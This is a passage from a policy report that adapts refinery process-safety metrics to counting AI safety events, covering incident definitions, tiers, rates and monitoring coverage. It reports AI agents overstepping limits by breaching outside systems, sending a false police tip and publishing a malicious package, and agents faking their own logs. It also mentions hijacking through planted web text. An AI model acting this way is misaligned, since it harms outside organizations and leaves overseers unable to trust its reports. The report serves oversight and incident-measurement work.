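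A model acting outside its authorized scope is the AI event most similar to a loss of containment. The operator sets the scope, and the model's activity either stays inside it or does not. The event counts even if nobody is hurt, and the 2026 disclosures suggest that it happens often enough to be worth counting.

U.S. agencies took a similar approach in October 2026, in voluntary guidance on training and testing AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), working with two security agencies, defined a "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the definition as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer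 system, a control incident originates in the AI system. Hoefer notes that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer.

The best basic event to count is an unauthorized action by a model. Loss of control over a model or its weights should also count, to include theft. Here, "AI safety event" means either of these once it crosses a stated threshold.

"Unauthorized" needs a fixed meaning, for the same reason that API needs a fixed rule about railcars. A developer who defined it after an event would have a motive to say that the model had permission. One simple rule is for the operator to list, before a run starts, the systems, accounts and people the model may act on, and to treat everything else as out of bounds. A developer could still write a very broad list, but an outside reviewer could see how broad it was.

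This rule differs from the federal definition in one respect. The agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker caused it, for example by planting text on a web page that hijacks the agent reading it, so they do not count the hijacking as a control incident. The TechRadar article calls this a blind spot. The distinction matters for finding the cause, but it is a poor way to decide whether to count the event. Gasoline on the ground is a leak whether the pipe corroded or a truck hit it, because the operator's boundary failed in both cases. The developer can record the cause in a separate field.

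Developers would need a separate log for misuse by a model's own users, much as a refinery needs an injury log beside its process safety count. The drawback is that if someone got past the safeguards and used a model's advice to poison a town's water, the developer would record the deaths only in the misuse log and would have no AI safety event to report. NIST may also separate attacks on AI systems from the harm that AI systems cause. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering one part of its revised incident guidance for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

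### Where the comparison with a leak holds

Some of API's rules apply to AI almost unchanged. Just as a spill counts even if a dike contains it, an agent that leaves its test environment has escaped even if the company's firewall stops it from going further. TechRadar estimates that only about half of the roughly 30 disclosed incidents reached outsiders, so counting only those would discard much of the information.

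API also has companies classify events by what happened, whatever the reason. This is useful for AI because people disagree strongly about what a model "meant" to do. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have been producing example content for its task and had not been trying to mislead anyone. That may be true and may matter a great deal for how Anthropic trains its next model, but the event counts either way because a false tip went to a real police website.

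The main reason to count small AI events is that they may share causes with large ones, but the case for this is less clear. The 2026 disclosures offer some support. Anthropic's reviewers first looked for breaches, then widened the search and found the visa forms and the tip. In all these incidents, agents under test could reach the live internet. According to HuffPost Greece, the company responded to the October cases by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, a measure it had previously applied only to some risky ones. But no AI catastrophe has occurred, so nobody can compare the causes of small events with those of a large one, as refiners could after explosions.

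### Where it breaks down

API can rank a release by its weight and hazard category, but AI harm has no agreed unit. A developer could count the systems an agent reached, the records it read, the hours before someone stopped it, the number of agents involved or the cost of repair. These measures can't be converted into one another, and each can mislead. The State Department received 20 forms and the Philadelphia police received one, but that one reported an invented sighting in a murder case and could have done more harm than the 20 unprocessed applications. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, but a single agent with the right password might have done as much.

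A model may also conceal what it did, which the inaccurate level gauge at Texas City could not do. METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs, so a developer cannot rely on an agent's own account. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for its results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimize the problem. A falling count could therefore mean that fewer events occurred or that models hid them better.

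Refineries have a milder version of this problem, as the unrecorded releases at Texas City showed. Developers can partly address it by keeping records where the agent cannot change them. The federal guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs, and the TechRadar article advises organizations to trust the logs of the system an agent acts on and to treat the agent's own record as an unverified claim. The Hugging Face case supports that advice, because the target noticed the attack before the developer traced it.

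Barriers against people and capable models can also fail faster than barriers against corrosion, whose progress an inspector can estimate between visits. Someone trying to steal weights or hijack an agent will switch methods when a defense works. Agents can also find gaps on their own, and according to the National Law Review, the agencies advise developers to design controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. A test environment that contained last year's model may not contain the next one. A good record therefore loses its value sooner for a developer than for a refinery whose equipment has not changed.

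Finally, software can spread without the physical limits on a chemical release, where a tank cannot release more than it holds and a gas cloud thins as it drifts. TechRadar reports that 15 systems installed a malicious software package that a model had put online during one of Anthropic's tests. Stolen weights can be copied any number of times, and nobody can recall them. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a worm that adapted its strategy as it copied itself from device to device.

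Using API's one-hour window, which separates a sudden release from a slow drip, would be a mistake here because a slow start does not make an AI event less dangerous. A developer also could not settle an event's severity on the day it found the event, and would need to be able to move it to a higher tier as the effects spread.

### What the law counts

California was the first U.S. state to require reports of serious AI incidents. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives four kinds:

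- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

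A catastrophic risk is defined separately, as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

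The contrast with refineries is greatest for model weights. If a thief copied the weights of a developer's most dangerous model and nobody had yet been hurt, the theft would not meet the first part of California's definition. An equivalent rule for refineries would have operators record a gasoline leak only after it had injured someone.

New York's RAISE Act will use the same four-part definition, and its text in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's almost word for word. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 cases. Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois has also adopted the definition.

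New York first passed a wider definition of "safety incident." JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that an incident needed only to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, for instance through autonomous behavior, the release of weights or the failure of safeguards. An event could count even if no one was hurt. The amendment replaced that test with California's.

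The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the term "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

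The EU's definition, like most of California's, requires that harm has occurred, but one seriously injured person is enough. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out how they can comply. The incidents it tells them to report include serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, such as cyberattacks and the removal of weights. That wording fits the Hugging Face breach much better than California's does. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach.

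### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

On August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reports. The definition can be read that way. Arnold and Llerena had examined its wording in July and reached a similar, though more tentative, conclusion.

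| Part of the definition | Words that matter | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | "death or bodily injury" | Nobody was hurt |
| Catastrophic risk materializes | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | Limited financial harm |
| Loss of control | "death or bodily injury" | Nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer | "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable, but probably not met |

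Only the fourth part was open to argument. An incident must meet all three of its conditions. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's finding about the faked logs came out in late August, after the hearing, and makes the condition about deception easier to meet.

The exemption for evaluations probably does not apply either. It covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure attacks on specified targets inside a closed environment. Mission Local summarizes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which makes the exemption sound wider than it is.

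The remaining question is whether the breach "materially increased catastrophic risk". It fits two kinds of conduct on the law's list, because the agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But its scale was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One could argue that 700 agents coordinating an attack on a real company shows a greater risk of something much worse, but Arnold and Llerena considered the link too remote, since almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential consequences in the same way.

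The office's spokesperson defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A high bar keeps trivial reports away from a small office. But a press release on the California Senate's website had presented the bill as covering "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", which a reader would expect to include what happened at Hugging Face. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. That bill would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident", according to the California Legislature's summary.

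A deeper problem with the fourth part is that a developer must work out whether an incident shows increased catastrophic risk before it knows whether to report it. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports exist to help people find that out. API avoids the problem by starting with a factual question. The Chemical Safety Board could count a leak without knowing how likely an explosion was.

Proposals to count more events have mostly focused on near misses. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggested that developers report potential harms that did not occur as well as harms that did. GovAI wants the mandatory regimes to add near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The federal guidance defines a control near miss as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident.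 Deciding what was foreseeable again requires judgment, so near misses fit better in a tier that companies use internally than in one that outsiders use for comparison.

### An illustrative set of tiers

The table below is this report's own illustration, and no company or regulator uses it. It follows API's structure, with the more serious events in Tier 1, but uses the kind of boundary the model crossed in place of kilograms.

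| Tier | What the developer would record | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI safety event that kills someone or puts them in hospital, costs outsiders $100,000 or more, enters an outside organization's non-public systems or data, or lets weights leave the developer's control | An agent breaks into another company's servers; a thief copies a model's weights |
| 2 | Any other case in which a model leaves its test environment, acts on an outside system or person without permission, or alters or disables monitoring | An agent submits a form to a real agency; an agent edits its own activity log |
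| 3 | Challenges to safeguards | A filter blocks an agent's attempt to reach the internet; a tester finds a way around a safeguard against misuse |
| 4 | Operating discipline | Share of test environments that staff checked for live connections before use; shutdown drills held |

The $100,000 figure comes from API and is only a placeholder, since nothing suggests that it marks an important threshold for AI. The other Tier 1 conditions matter more. They depend on whether a boundary was crossed, which investigators can usually determine from the records of the organization on the other side.

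Here is how the main cases would come out.

| Case | California's definition | Federal control incident | Illustrative tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Not met, according to state officials | Yes | 1 |
| Medicare portal | Probably not met | Probably | 1 or 2 |
| Three organizations in Anthropic's tests | Not met, according to Mission Local | Disputable | 1, three times |
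| Visa forms | Not met | Probably | 2 |

The Hugging Face breach is the easiest to classify, because the agents got into another company's systems. If Tier 1 instead covered only injuries and costs, as API's fire criterion does, a breach with limited financial harm could have ended up in Tier 2. The 700 agents would still make one event, since API counts a release once however many people it hurts. That seems right, but an attack by a single agent would also count as one event, and API's severity points offer no obvious way to score the difference.

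The Medicare portal incident is harder to classify because a government portal has both public pages and records that only an account holder should see. TechRadar calls the incident a breach, which suggests that the agent got into the non-public part, and that would make it a Tier 1 event. If the agent misused only the public pages, the event is Tier 2. 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese article that draws on the Washington Post, describes another borderline case that Anthropic disclosed, in which an agent used a flaw in a state government website to get public data for free. The data were not secret, but the agent had no permission to get them that way, so the draft table would make this a Tier 2 event. A website owner who had been charging for the data might disagree with that classification.

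The word "uninstructed" is hard to apply to Anthropic's three breaches. The models were carrying out a hacking exercise that their instructions described as an offline simulation, but a human mistake had connected the test machines to the internet. All three breaches would count under the draft tiers because Anthropic had not authorized its models to act on those organizations, although one could argue that the models did what they were told and that their conduct was not a control incident. A refinery would likewise count a spill caused by a drawing that marked the wrong valve as closed. The malicious package counts as one event, even though 15 systems installed it.

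The visa forms are the hardest to count, even though they did the least harm. If a single run sent all 19 of the August forms, the total is two events, counting the one in May. If 19 separate runs each sent one, the total is 20. A developer would have to choose a rule, such as one event per run, and keep to it, or its figures could change tenfold without any change in how its models behaved.

It is also debatable whether these events should be in Tier 2 at all. Twenty incomplete applications that nobody processed seem comparable to the 10 kg propane leak, which is too small for Tier 2. A minimum could limit Tier 2 to events where the outsider had to do something to put things right. But that would also exclude the false murder tip, which did no harm only because the police website had a good spam filter, so the developer's tier would depend on somebody else's defenses. Without a minimum,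 Tier 2 will contain some trivial events, but that is probably the better mistake while nobody knows which small events matter.

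## Turning counts into rates and reading the trend

A refinery with 3,000 workers will usually have more leaks than one with 300, even if both are equally well run, so raw counts cannot show which of the two is safer. API has companies convert their Tier 1 and Tier 2 counts into rates, with the same arithmetic as the injury rate:

event rate = number of events × 200,000 ÷ total work hours

Suppose a company has two Tier 1 events in a year when its workforce works 4 million hours, about the total for 2,000 full-time workers. Its Tier 1 rate is 2 × 200,000 ÷ 4,000,000 = 0.1, or one event a year for every 1,000 workers. API also allows a multiplier of 1,000,000, which would make the rate 0.5, so anyone comparing two companies has to check that both used the same multiplier.

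### Why API divides by work hours

API chose work hours as a compromise, even though a leak depends more on the equipment and its contents than on how many people are nearby. It wanted a figure that companies should already have, that bears some relation to harm, and that suits many kinds of plant. The drafting committee decided that throughput (the amount of material a plant processes) and the Dow Fire and Explosion Index (a score of how hazardous a process unit is) did not strike that balance. One likely problem with throughput is that a refinery's barrels can't be meaningfully compared with the few tons of a specialty chemical that another plant makes.

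The total includes contractors, who can make up half the workforce at a refinery and accounted for all the deaths at Texas City. It leaves out major construction projects, because the hours worked by temporary builders would lower the rate without making the plant safer. If the company above added 4 million construction hours, its rate would drop from 0.1 to 0.05 with the same two events.

Dividing by hours worked can also penalize automation, as a questioner pointed out at a hearing the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) held in Houston in July 2012. If an automated plant has one event in 1 million hours and a labor-intensive plant has two in 3 million, the automated plant has the higher rate (0.2 versus 0.13 events per 200,000 hours) despite having half as many events. Manuel Gomez, the Board's director of recommendations, replied that most people considered hours as good an approximation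 as any, and that individual sites could try production volume or a unit's running hours instead (transcript, CSB 2012).

### Industry rates since 2011

API publishes yearly totals for U.S. refineries. The companies that reported for 2025 ran 94 percent of the country's refining capacity.

| Year | Refineries | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 events | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 75 | 165 | 0.123 | 359 | 0.268 |
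| 2012 | 78 | 106 | 0.075 | 315 | 0.223 |
| 2013 | 80 | 100 | 0.071 | 315 | 0.224 |
| 2014 | 85 | 118 | 0.078 | 319 | 0.211 |
| 2015 | 95 | 147 | 0.095 | 290 | 0.188 |
| 2016 | 96 | 84 | 0.055 | 260 | 0.170 |
| 2017 | 92 | 101 | 0.072 | 253 | 0.179 |
| 2018 | 100 | 91 | 0.056 | 281 | 0.173 |
| 2019 | 99 | 102 | 0.061 | 264 | 0.157 |
| 2020 | 101 | 85 | 0.061 | 182 | 0.131 |
| 2021 | 96 | 96 | 0.077 | 219 | 0.176 |
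| 2022 | 95 | 92 | 0.068 | 233 | 0.173 |
| 2023 | 96 | 85 | 0.060 | 211 | 0.150 |
| 2024 | 94 | 90 | 0.065 | 234 | 0.170 |
| 2025 | 92 | 77 | 0.057 | 182 | 0.136 |

(API's own table has 0.2861 for the 2011 Tier 2 rate and its chart has 0.2681. The chart's figure fits the count, so the table probably has two digits swapped.)

Because single-year rates fluctuate, API prefers a five-year rolling average. It reports that these averages have fallen by 33 percent for Tier 1 and 34 percent for Tier 2 since 2012, and have leveled off in recent years. Starting from 2012 somewhat exaggerates the decline, because that year's average covers only two years, one of which is 2011, the worst in the series. Since 2015, the first year with a full five-year average, the declines are 26 and 28 percent. The Tier 1 average reached its low of 0.061 in 2020 and was 0.066 in 2025.

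American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), another trade association, goes further and states on its *Health & Safety* page that Tier 1 rates have halved over the last decade. That may be true of AFPM's own data, which also covers petrochemical sites, but the trend in API's series depends on the years one picks. API's Tier 1 rate halved from 2011 to 2020, fell 9 percent from 2012 to 2022, and rose 5 percent from 2016 to 2025.

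The European Tier 1 rate for 2024 was a third of the American one, but the two don't appear to be directly comparable. Concawe, the European refiners' research association, received reports of 65 Tier 1 events and 585 million work hours for that year, which gives a rate of 0.022. Those hours appear to include marketing staff, who sell and distribute fuel and spend little time near a refinery process. A comparison would need the refinery hours alone.

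### Too few events to judge a company

In 2012 the Board reviewed the standard it had asked API to write. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* called the four tiers a useful framework, but objected that Tier 1 and Tier 2 events would probably be too few to measure the performance of individual sites, or of "many or possibly most companies". The Board had hired a statistician from RAND, a research organization, to check. According to Gomez, the analysis found that the rate at a site with 500 to 1,000 workers would have to double before the figures could reliably show a change.

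Kelly Keim, who represented API's drafting committee at the hearing, agreed that early data showed significantly more Tier 2 events than Tier 1 events, which makes trends easier to see. But he declined to give even the total number of events so far, because API did not yet consider the data mature. API also limited its claims for the numbers. A guiding principle in its presentation on the standard is that an indicator should be statistically valid at "one or more" of three levels (industry, company and facility), so an indicator valid only for the whole industry would qualify (API, 2024).

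Later data let us check the argument. In 2025 the average refinery had less than one Tier 1 event and the average company had about three. Suppose a company that averages two a year halves its true risk, to an average of one a year. We can estimate how long the improvement would take to show in its counts with the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events, which gives the chance of each possible count for a known average. The company has evidence of improvement when, at the old rate, the chance of a count that low or lower would have been less than 5 percent.

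| Years of data | Events expected at the old rate | Highest count that would be evidence of improvement | Chance of a count that low after halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | None, since even zero is not enough | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 14% |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 44% |
| 10 | 20 | 12 | 79% |

One year without an event is not enough to show that a company's risk has fallen, because a company whose risk had not changed would still have a 14 percent chance of such a year. The company needs about ten years of data to have close to the customary 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. That assumes it knows its old rate exactly. If it has to estimate the old rate from its records, it needs nearly twenty years of data from before the change and nearly twenty from after.

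Detecting a halving in the event rate requires a period in which about 20 events would be expected at the old rate. This gives some support to Keim's argument about Tier 2. The average company in API's data has about ten Tier 1 and Tier 2 events a year combined, so it could detect a halving in two years. The average refinery has fewer than three, so it would need about seven years. Donald Holmstrom, a CSB investigator, complained at the hearing that nobody could use such infrequent events to pursue a 10 percent reduction. Detecting a reduction that small would take about 600 expected events, more than two years of data from the entire U.S. refining industry.

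Real counts also vary more than the Poisson model assumes. The Tier 2 rate rose by a third from 2020 to 2021 and fell by a fifth from 2024 to 2025, and chance alone would seldom produce swings that large. Refineries share weather, fuel demand and maintenance cycles, so their counts may rise and fall together. AFPM warns that comparing one year with the next can lead to "premature conclusions". A five-year average smooths out much of this variation, but a real deterioration takes five years to show in full.

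To address the small numbers, Gomez proposed also counting releases that safety devices handled as designed, permitted emissions, slow leaks that never reach the one-hour threshold, and small fires that workers put out with steam. API still leaves most of these out of Tiers 1 and 2. The CSB nevertheless closed its recommendation in October 2022 as an acceptable alternative. In its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the CSB credits API with additions such as mandatory severity weighting and regrets the lack of outside members on the committee, but does not return to the problem of small numbers.

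### What a year without events allows

A company with no events has a rate of zero, but its risk may still be above zero. Statisticians use the "rule of three": if nothing has happened in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If each trial has a probability p of an event, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so at any rate above 3/n, a clean record would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring.

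If the company with 4 million work hours had no Tier 1 events in a year, its true rate could still be 3 events per 4 million hours, or 0.15 per 200,000 hours. That is more than twice the 2025 industry average. It would need about 10.5 million hours without an event, or over two and a half years, to show that it was better than average.

The rule of three is just as useful for tests of AI agents. If a model takes no unauthorized action in 10,000 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the developer then released it for a million runs, it could cause 300 AI safety events even though the test was sound. Anthropic's review of about 141,000 test runs found three breaches, or about one for every 47,000 runs. If the review had found none, the company still could not have ruled out that same rate.

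This arithmetic assumes the trials are independent. The roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case shared a message board, so treating them as 1,200 separate trials would overstate the evidence. A developer will also rarely have even a few years of data on the same model, but it can repeat a test thousands of times in a week, which no refinery can do with its startups. Repeated testing can solve the problem of small numbers for behavior that appears in tests, if the model behaves the same way in real use.

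### When the definitions change

A trend is also reliable only if the definitions stay the same. The 2016 edition's higher cost threshold for fires would lower the Tier 1 count, and its lower thresholds for indoor releases would raise it. Between 2015 and 2016 the number of Tier 1 events fell from 147 to 84, much too large a drop to be chance. Some of the drop may have come from fires that moved into Tier 2. But that would leave the two tiers' total unchanged, and the total fell from 437 to 344. The plants, the way companies reported or some other part of the definitions must have changed as well.

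The 2021 edition narrowed the definitions further. Outdoor releases of strong acids and bases moved from Tier 1 to the lowest category of Tier 2, and releases of moderate ones dropped out of Tier 2. CCPS acknowledges that this may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount of corrosive material that escapes, and that revised definitions of containment, direct cost and indoor releases could also lower the counts. Both reported rates rose in 2021. If companies had already switched to the new edition by then, the underlying deterioration was probably larger than the published increase.

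API presents 2011 to 2025 as one continuous series without marking either change. Its annual survey records the material and consequences of each event, so API could remove the acid releases from the earlier years and see how much of the decline remains. A developer that changes its definition of an AI safety event could likewise publish one year's count under both definitions.

The effect can be far larger for minor events. The Board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, recalled a presentation about near misses at Texas City after the explosion. The refinery had as many as 23,000 a year under one definition and a few hundred under another.

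### Choosing a denominator for AI

The objection about automated plants applies even more strongly to AI developers. Their agents do work that takes little staff time, so staff hours would be a nearly useless denominator. Several others are available, and the choice can determine whether a developer seems to be getting safer. The table below illustrates this with invented figures for a developer whose AI safety events double from 10 to 20 in a year.

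| Denominator | Year 1 | Year 2 | Events per unit, year 1 | Events per unit, year 2 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 50 million | 1.0 per million | 0.4 per million | Much safer |
| Tool-using runs | 20 million | 40 million | 0.5 per million | 0.5 per million | No change |
| Users | 100 million | 125 million | 0.10 per million | 0.16 per million | Less safe |
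| Training runs | 5 | 4 | 2 each | 5 each | Much less safe |

Agent-hours, the time agents spend working, are the closest equivalent to work hours. They grow quickly when agents take on longer tasks or a developer runs many copies at once, and a faster model does more in each hour. The number of users matters more for misuse, but it is a poor denominator for events in internal tests, which have no users. Training runs are too few and too different in size to give a stable rate.

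Tool-using runs look like the best of the four. An agent needs tools such as a browser or a command line to act on an outside system, so it could cross a boundary in any of these runs. A developer should also have the figure in its logs. But a run may last two minutes or two weeks, so publishing agent-hours as well would help.

The developer should also calculate separate rates for testing and customer use. Three breaches in 141,000 test runs come to about 21 per million. Including 100 million customer runs with no known events would lower the rate about 700-fold, to 0.03 per million. API avoids a similar distortion by subtracting construction hours.

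### How monitoring raises the count

A developer can only count the events it finds, so better monitoring can make it look more dangerous. When Anthropic searched more widely in 2026, it found and counted earlier incidents involving visa forms and a false murder tip.

The same thing happens at refineries with minor events that are recorded only if workers report them. A survey before the Texas City explosion found that workers feared punishment for reporting. Kim Nibarger of the United Steelworkers told the Board that workers became more willing to report after the refinery adopted a program that gave them a larger part in investigations. An increase in reported near misses under those conditions could well be a good sign.

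A developer can make such changes easier to interpret by publishing its monitoring coverage, the share of runs it checks, beside the number of events. This example is also this report's own.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs checked | 10% | 60% |
| Events found | 5 | 18 |
| Estimated events in all runs | 50 | 30 |

The count more than triples, but the estimated total falls by 40 percent. That improvement is uncertain because the plausible ranges overlap. Five events found in a tenth of the runs are compatible with a total of about 16 to 117, and 18 events found in 60 percent of the runs are compatible with a total of about 18 to 47.

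Dividing by coverage works only if the developer picks the runs to review at random and its reviewers recognize every event in them. A developer that checks its riskiest runs first would overestimate the total, and one whose agents hide what they do, as some did in the Hugging Face case, would underestimate it. A developer could measure how much its reviewers miss by planting staged violations in the logs, and publish the share they catch. A monitor that covers every run but catches half of the staged violations is about as informative as a perfect one that covers half of the runs.

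Late discoveries also change the count. Anthropic took more than two months to find the Philadelphia tip, so any figure it published in August would have been too low. Concawe revised its 2023 data after members sent in new information the following year. A developer would similarly have to assign each event to the year it happened and correct earlier totals. Otherwise, events found by a better search of old logs would make the current year look worse.

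## Choosing indicators that warn before an accident

A developer can divide its count of AI safety events by its number of tool-using runs, but, as at refineries, serious events are too rare for this rate to show within a year or two whether safeguards are getting weaker. Refiners therefore also measure the safeguards themselves, which they can check every week whether or not anything has gone wrong. A refinery could track thousands of things, but most would give no warning of an explosion, so its managers need a way to choose which to track.

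The best-known method is "dual assurance", which the Baker panel endorsed. It comes from *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), which Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, wrote with a chemical industry trade association. The document came out of work that began after BP's accidents at Grangemouth.

### How a plant picks its indicators

The method starts from possible accidents, not from the data a plant happens to have. A team lists what could go wrong, such as a tank overflowing, and what could cause it. For each cause, the team lists the barriers that should prevent it. The regulator calls these "risk control systems", and they are broader than single devices. Inspection and maintenance is one, and staff competence is another. For each barrier, the team then does the following:

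1. It writes down what success would look like, such as no breakdowns of safety-critical equipment due to wear.
2. It chooses a lagging indicator that shows directly when the barrier has not achieved this.
3. It identifies the parts of the barrier that matter most, which are usually tasks that people must do correctly every time, tasks they do very often, and anything that deteriorates.
4. It chooses one or two leading indicators for those parts.
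5. It asks senior managers to set a tolerance for each leading indicator, meaning the point at which they will step in.

Managers set the tolerance because the person responsible for the work benefits from a lenient one. They also have to follow up every time a figure falls outside it, or there is little point in collecting the figure.

The Health and Safety Executive defines a leading indicator as one that counts weaknesses found by routine checks, and a lagging indicator as one that counts weaknesses revealed by incidents. A valve that sticks on a test bench adds to the leading figure, but the same valve sticking while the plant is running adds to the lagging one. This rule is easier to apply than asking which event comes earlier in a chain of causes.

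The regulator's main example is a chemical storage site with 160 large tanks, which receives flammable, toxic and corrosive liquids by ship. The site has ten barriers. For inspection and maintenance, the team considers five lagging indicators and four leading ones, and keeps three:

- **Lagging:** the number of unexpected losses of containment caused by failures of hoses, valves, pipes, tanks and similar equipment
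- **Leading:** the percentage of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when staff inspect or test it
- **Leading:** the percentage of resulting maintenance jobs that staff finish on time

The team drops the number of fires caused by faulty electrical equipment as an indicator because such fires should be too rare for a count to be useful. It also drops the percentage of inspections done on schedule, a very common indicator. Whether equipment works is closer to the site's goal, and staff have to do the inspections to find that out.

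The regulator does not always follow its own reasoning. Its indicator for operating procedures is the percentage that staff review and revise by the due date. This has the same weakness as the inspection schedule, because a manager could sign off an incorrect procedure on time every year and score 100 percent.

Large companies also have to combine figures from many sites. One option in the guide is a traffic-light system, in which the company's light for a barrier turns red if any site's light is red. Under that rule, BP's combined figures could not have hidden one refinery's bad trend.

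### An example with relief valves

To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose a refinery has 500 relief valves and takes each one to a workshop for testing every five years, so 100 are due each year.

| Measure | Type | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Times a relief valve failed to open when pressure rose too high | Lagging | 0 |
| Valves past their test date | Leading | 5 of 100 |
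| Tested valves that opened at the right pressure | Leading | 86 of 95 |

A manager who saw only the first two rows would probably be satisfied. Nothing failed in service, and the crew tested 95 percent of the valves on time. But nine of the 95 tested valves, or 9.5 percent, would not have opened when they should have. (Technicians have to test each valve before they clean it, because cleaning can free a valve that would have stuck.)

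The test results also show roughly how many valves are stuck at any moment. If valves fail at a steady rate, one that technicians find stuck has on average been stuck for half of the time since its last test. So:

share of valves stuck at any moment ≈ yearly failure rate × years between tests ÷ 2

The yearly failure rate here is about 1.9 percent, so the share of valves stuck at any time is 1.9 × 5 ÷ 2, or nearly 5 percent, which is about 24 of the 500 valves. If the refinery fell behind and tested each valve only every ten years, about 47 would be stuck. Overdue tests matter, but five late valves make very little difference compared with a failure rate this high.

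The zero in the first row is weak evidence that the valves are in good condition. If pressure rises high enough to need a relief valve ten times a year, and each valve has a 5 percent chance of being stuck, the refinery has about a 60 percent chance of getting through the year without a failure.

This is a problem for one piece of the regulator's advice. When leading indicators look poor but the lagging indicator looks fine, the Health and Safety Executive concludes that the company is probably measuring something too far removed from the control that matters. A manager who followed that advice here might stop tracking the test results, even though the refinery had only been lucky. The advice for the opposite case is sounder. If the leading indicators are on target and the lagging one is poor, the barrier probably doesn't work. Texas City's figures for overdue inspections and leaks showed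 this pattern.

### The evidence that leading indicators predict accidents

The formula links late tests to stuck valves, but there is much less evidence that refineries with worse leading indicators go on to have more explosions. The regulator lists benefits that companies reported, including that they had "avoided discovering weaknesses through costly incidents", but gives no figures to support them.

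In a 2009 paper, Andrew Hopkins, the safety researcher whom API quoted, criticized both the Baker panel and the British regulator for using the terms "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently. His argument for measuring whether controls work is conceptual. It is a good reason to prefer valve test results to inspection schedules, but it is not a test of whether either predicts accidents.

API's standard makes such a test difficult. The CSB objected in its 2012 review that API had set no common definitions or rates for Tiers 3 and 4, so the figures would be useful only within a single site. A researcher can't compare 90 refineries if one counts stuck valves, another counts alarms and a third counts late training.

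If all refineries recorded even one leading indicator the same way, the test would be fairly easy. In 2025, 92 refineries reported 77 Tier 1 events. Suppose a researcher split the refineries into the 46 with better scores on the indicator and the 46 with worse, and both halves worked similar hours.

| Suppose the worse half's true rate is | Expected Tier 1 events, worse half and better half | Data needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference |
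|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 51 and 26 | Less than a year |
| 20 percent higher | 42 and 35 | About ten years |

Testing would quickly confirm a strong indicator, and a weak one might not be worth collecting. Even a good result would show only that the indicator predicts Tier 1 events, many of which are far smaller than the explosion at Texas City.

The CSB also thought that some events API leaves out of Tiers 1 and 2, such as releases that control systems keep below the thresholds, could reasonably count as predictors of serious failures. Sites can choose whether to record such releases in Tier 3.

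Near-miss counts depend on workers' reports, so the Board also wanted the standard to use firmer language against retaliation toward employees who report near misses or insist on repairs.

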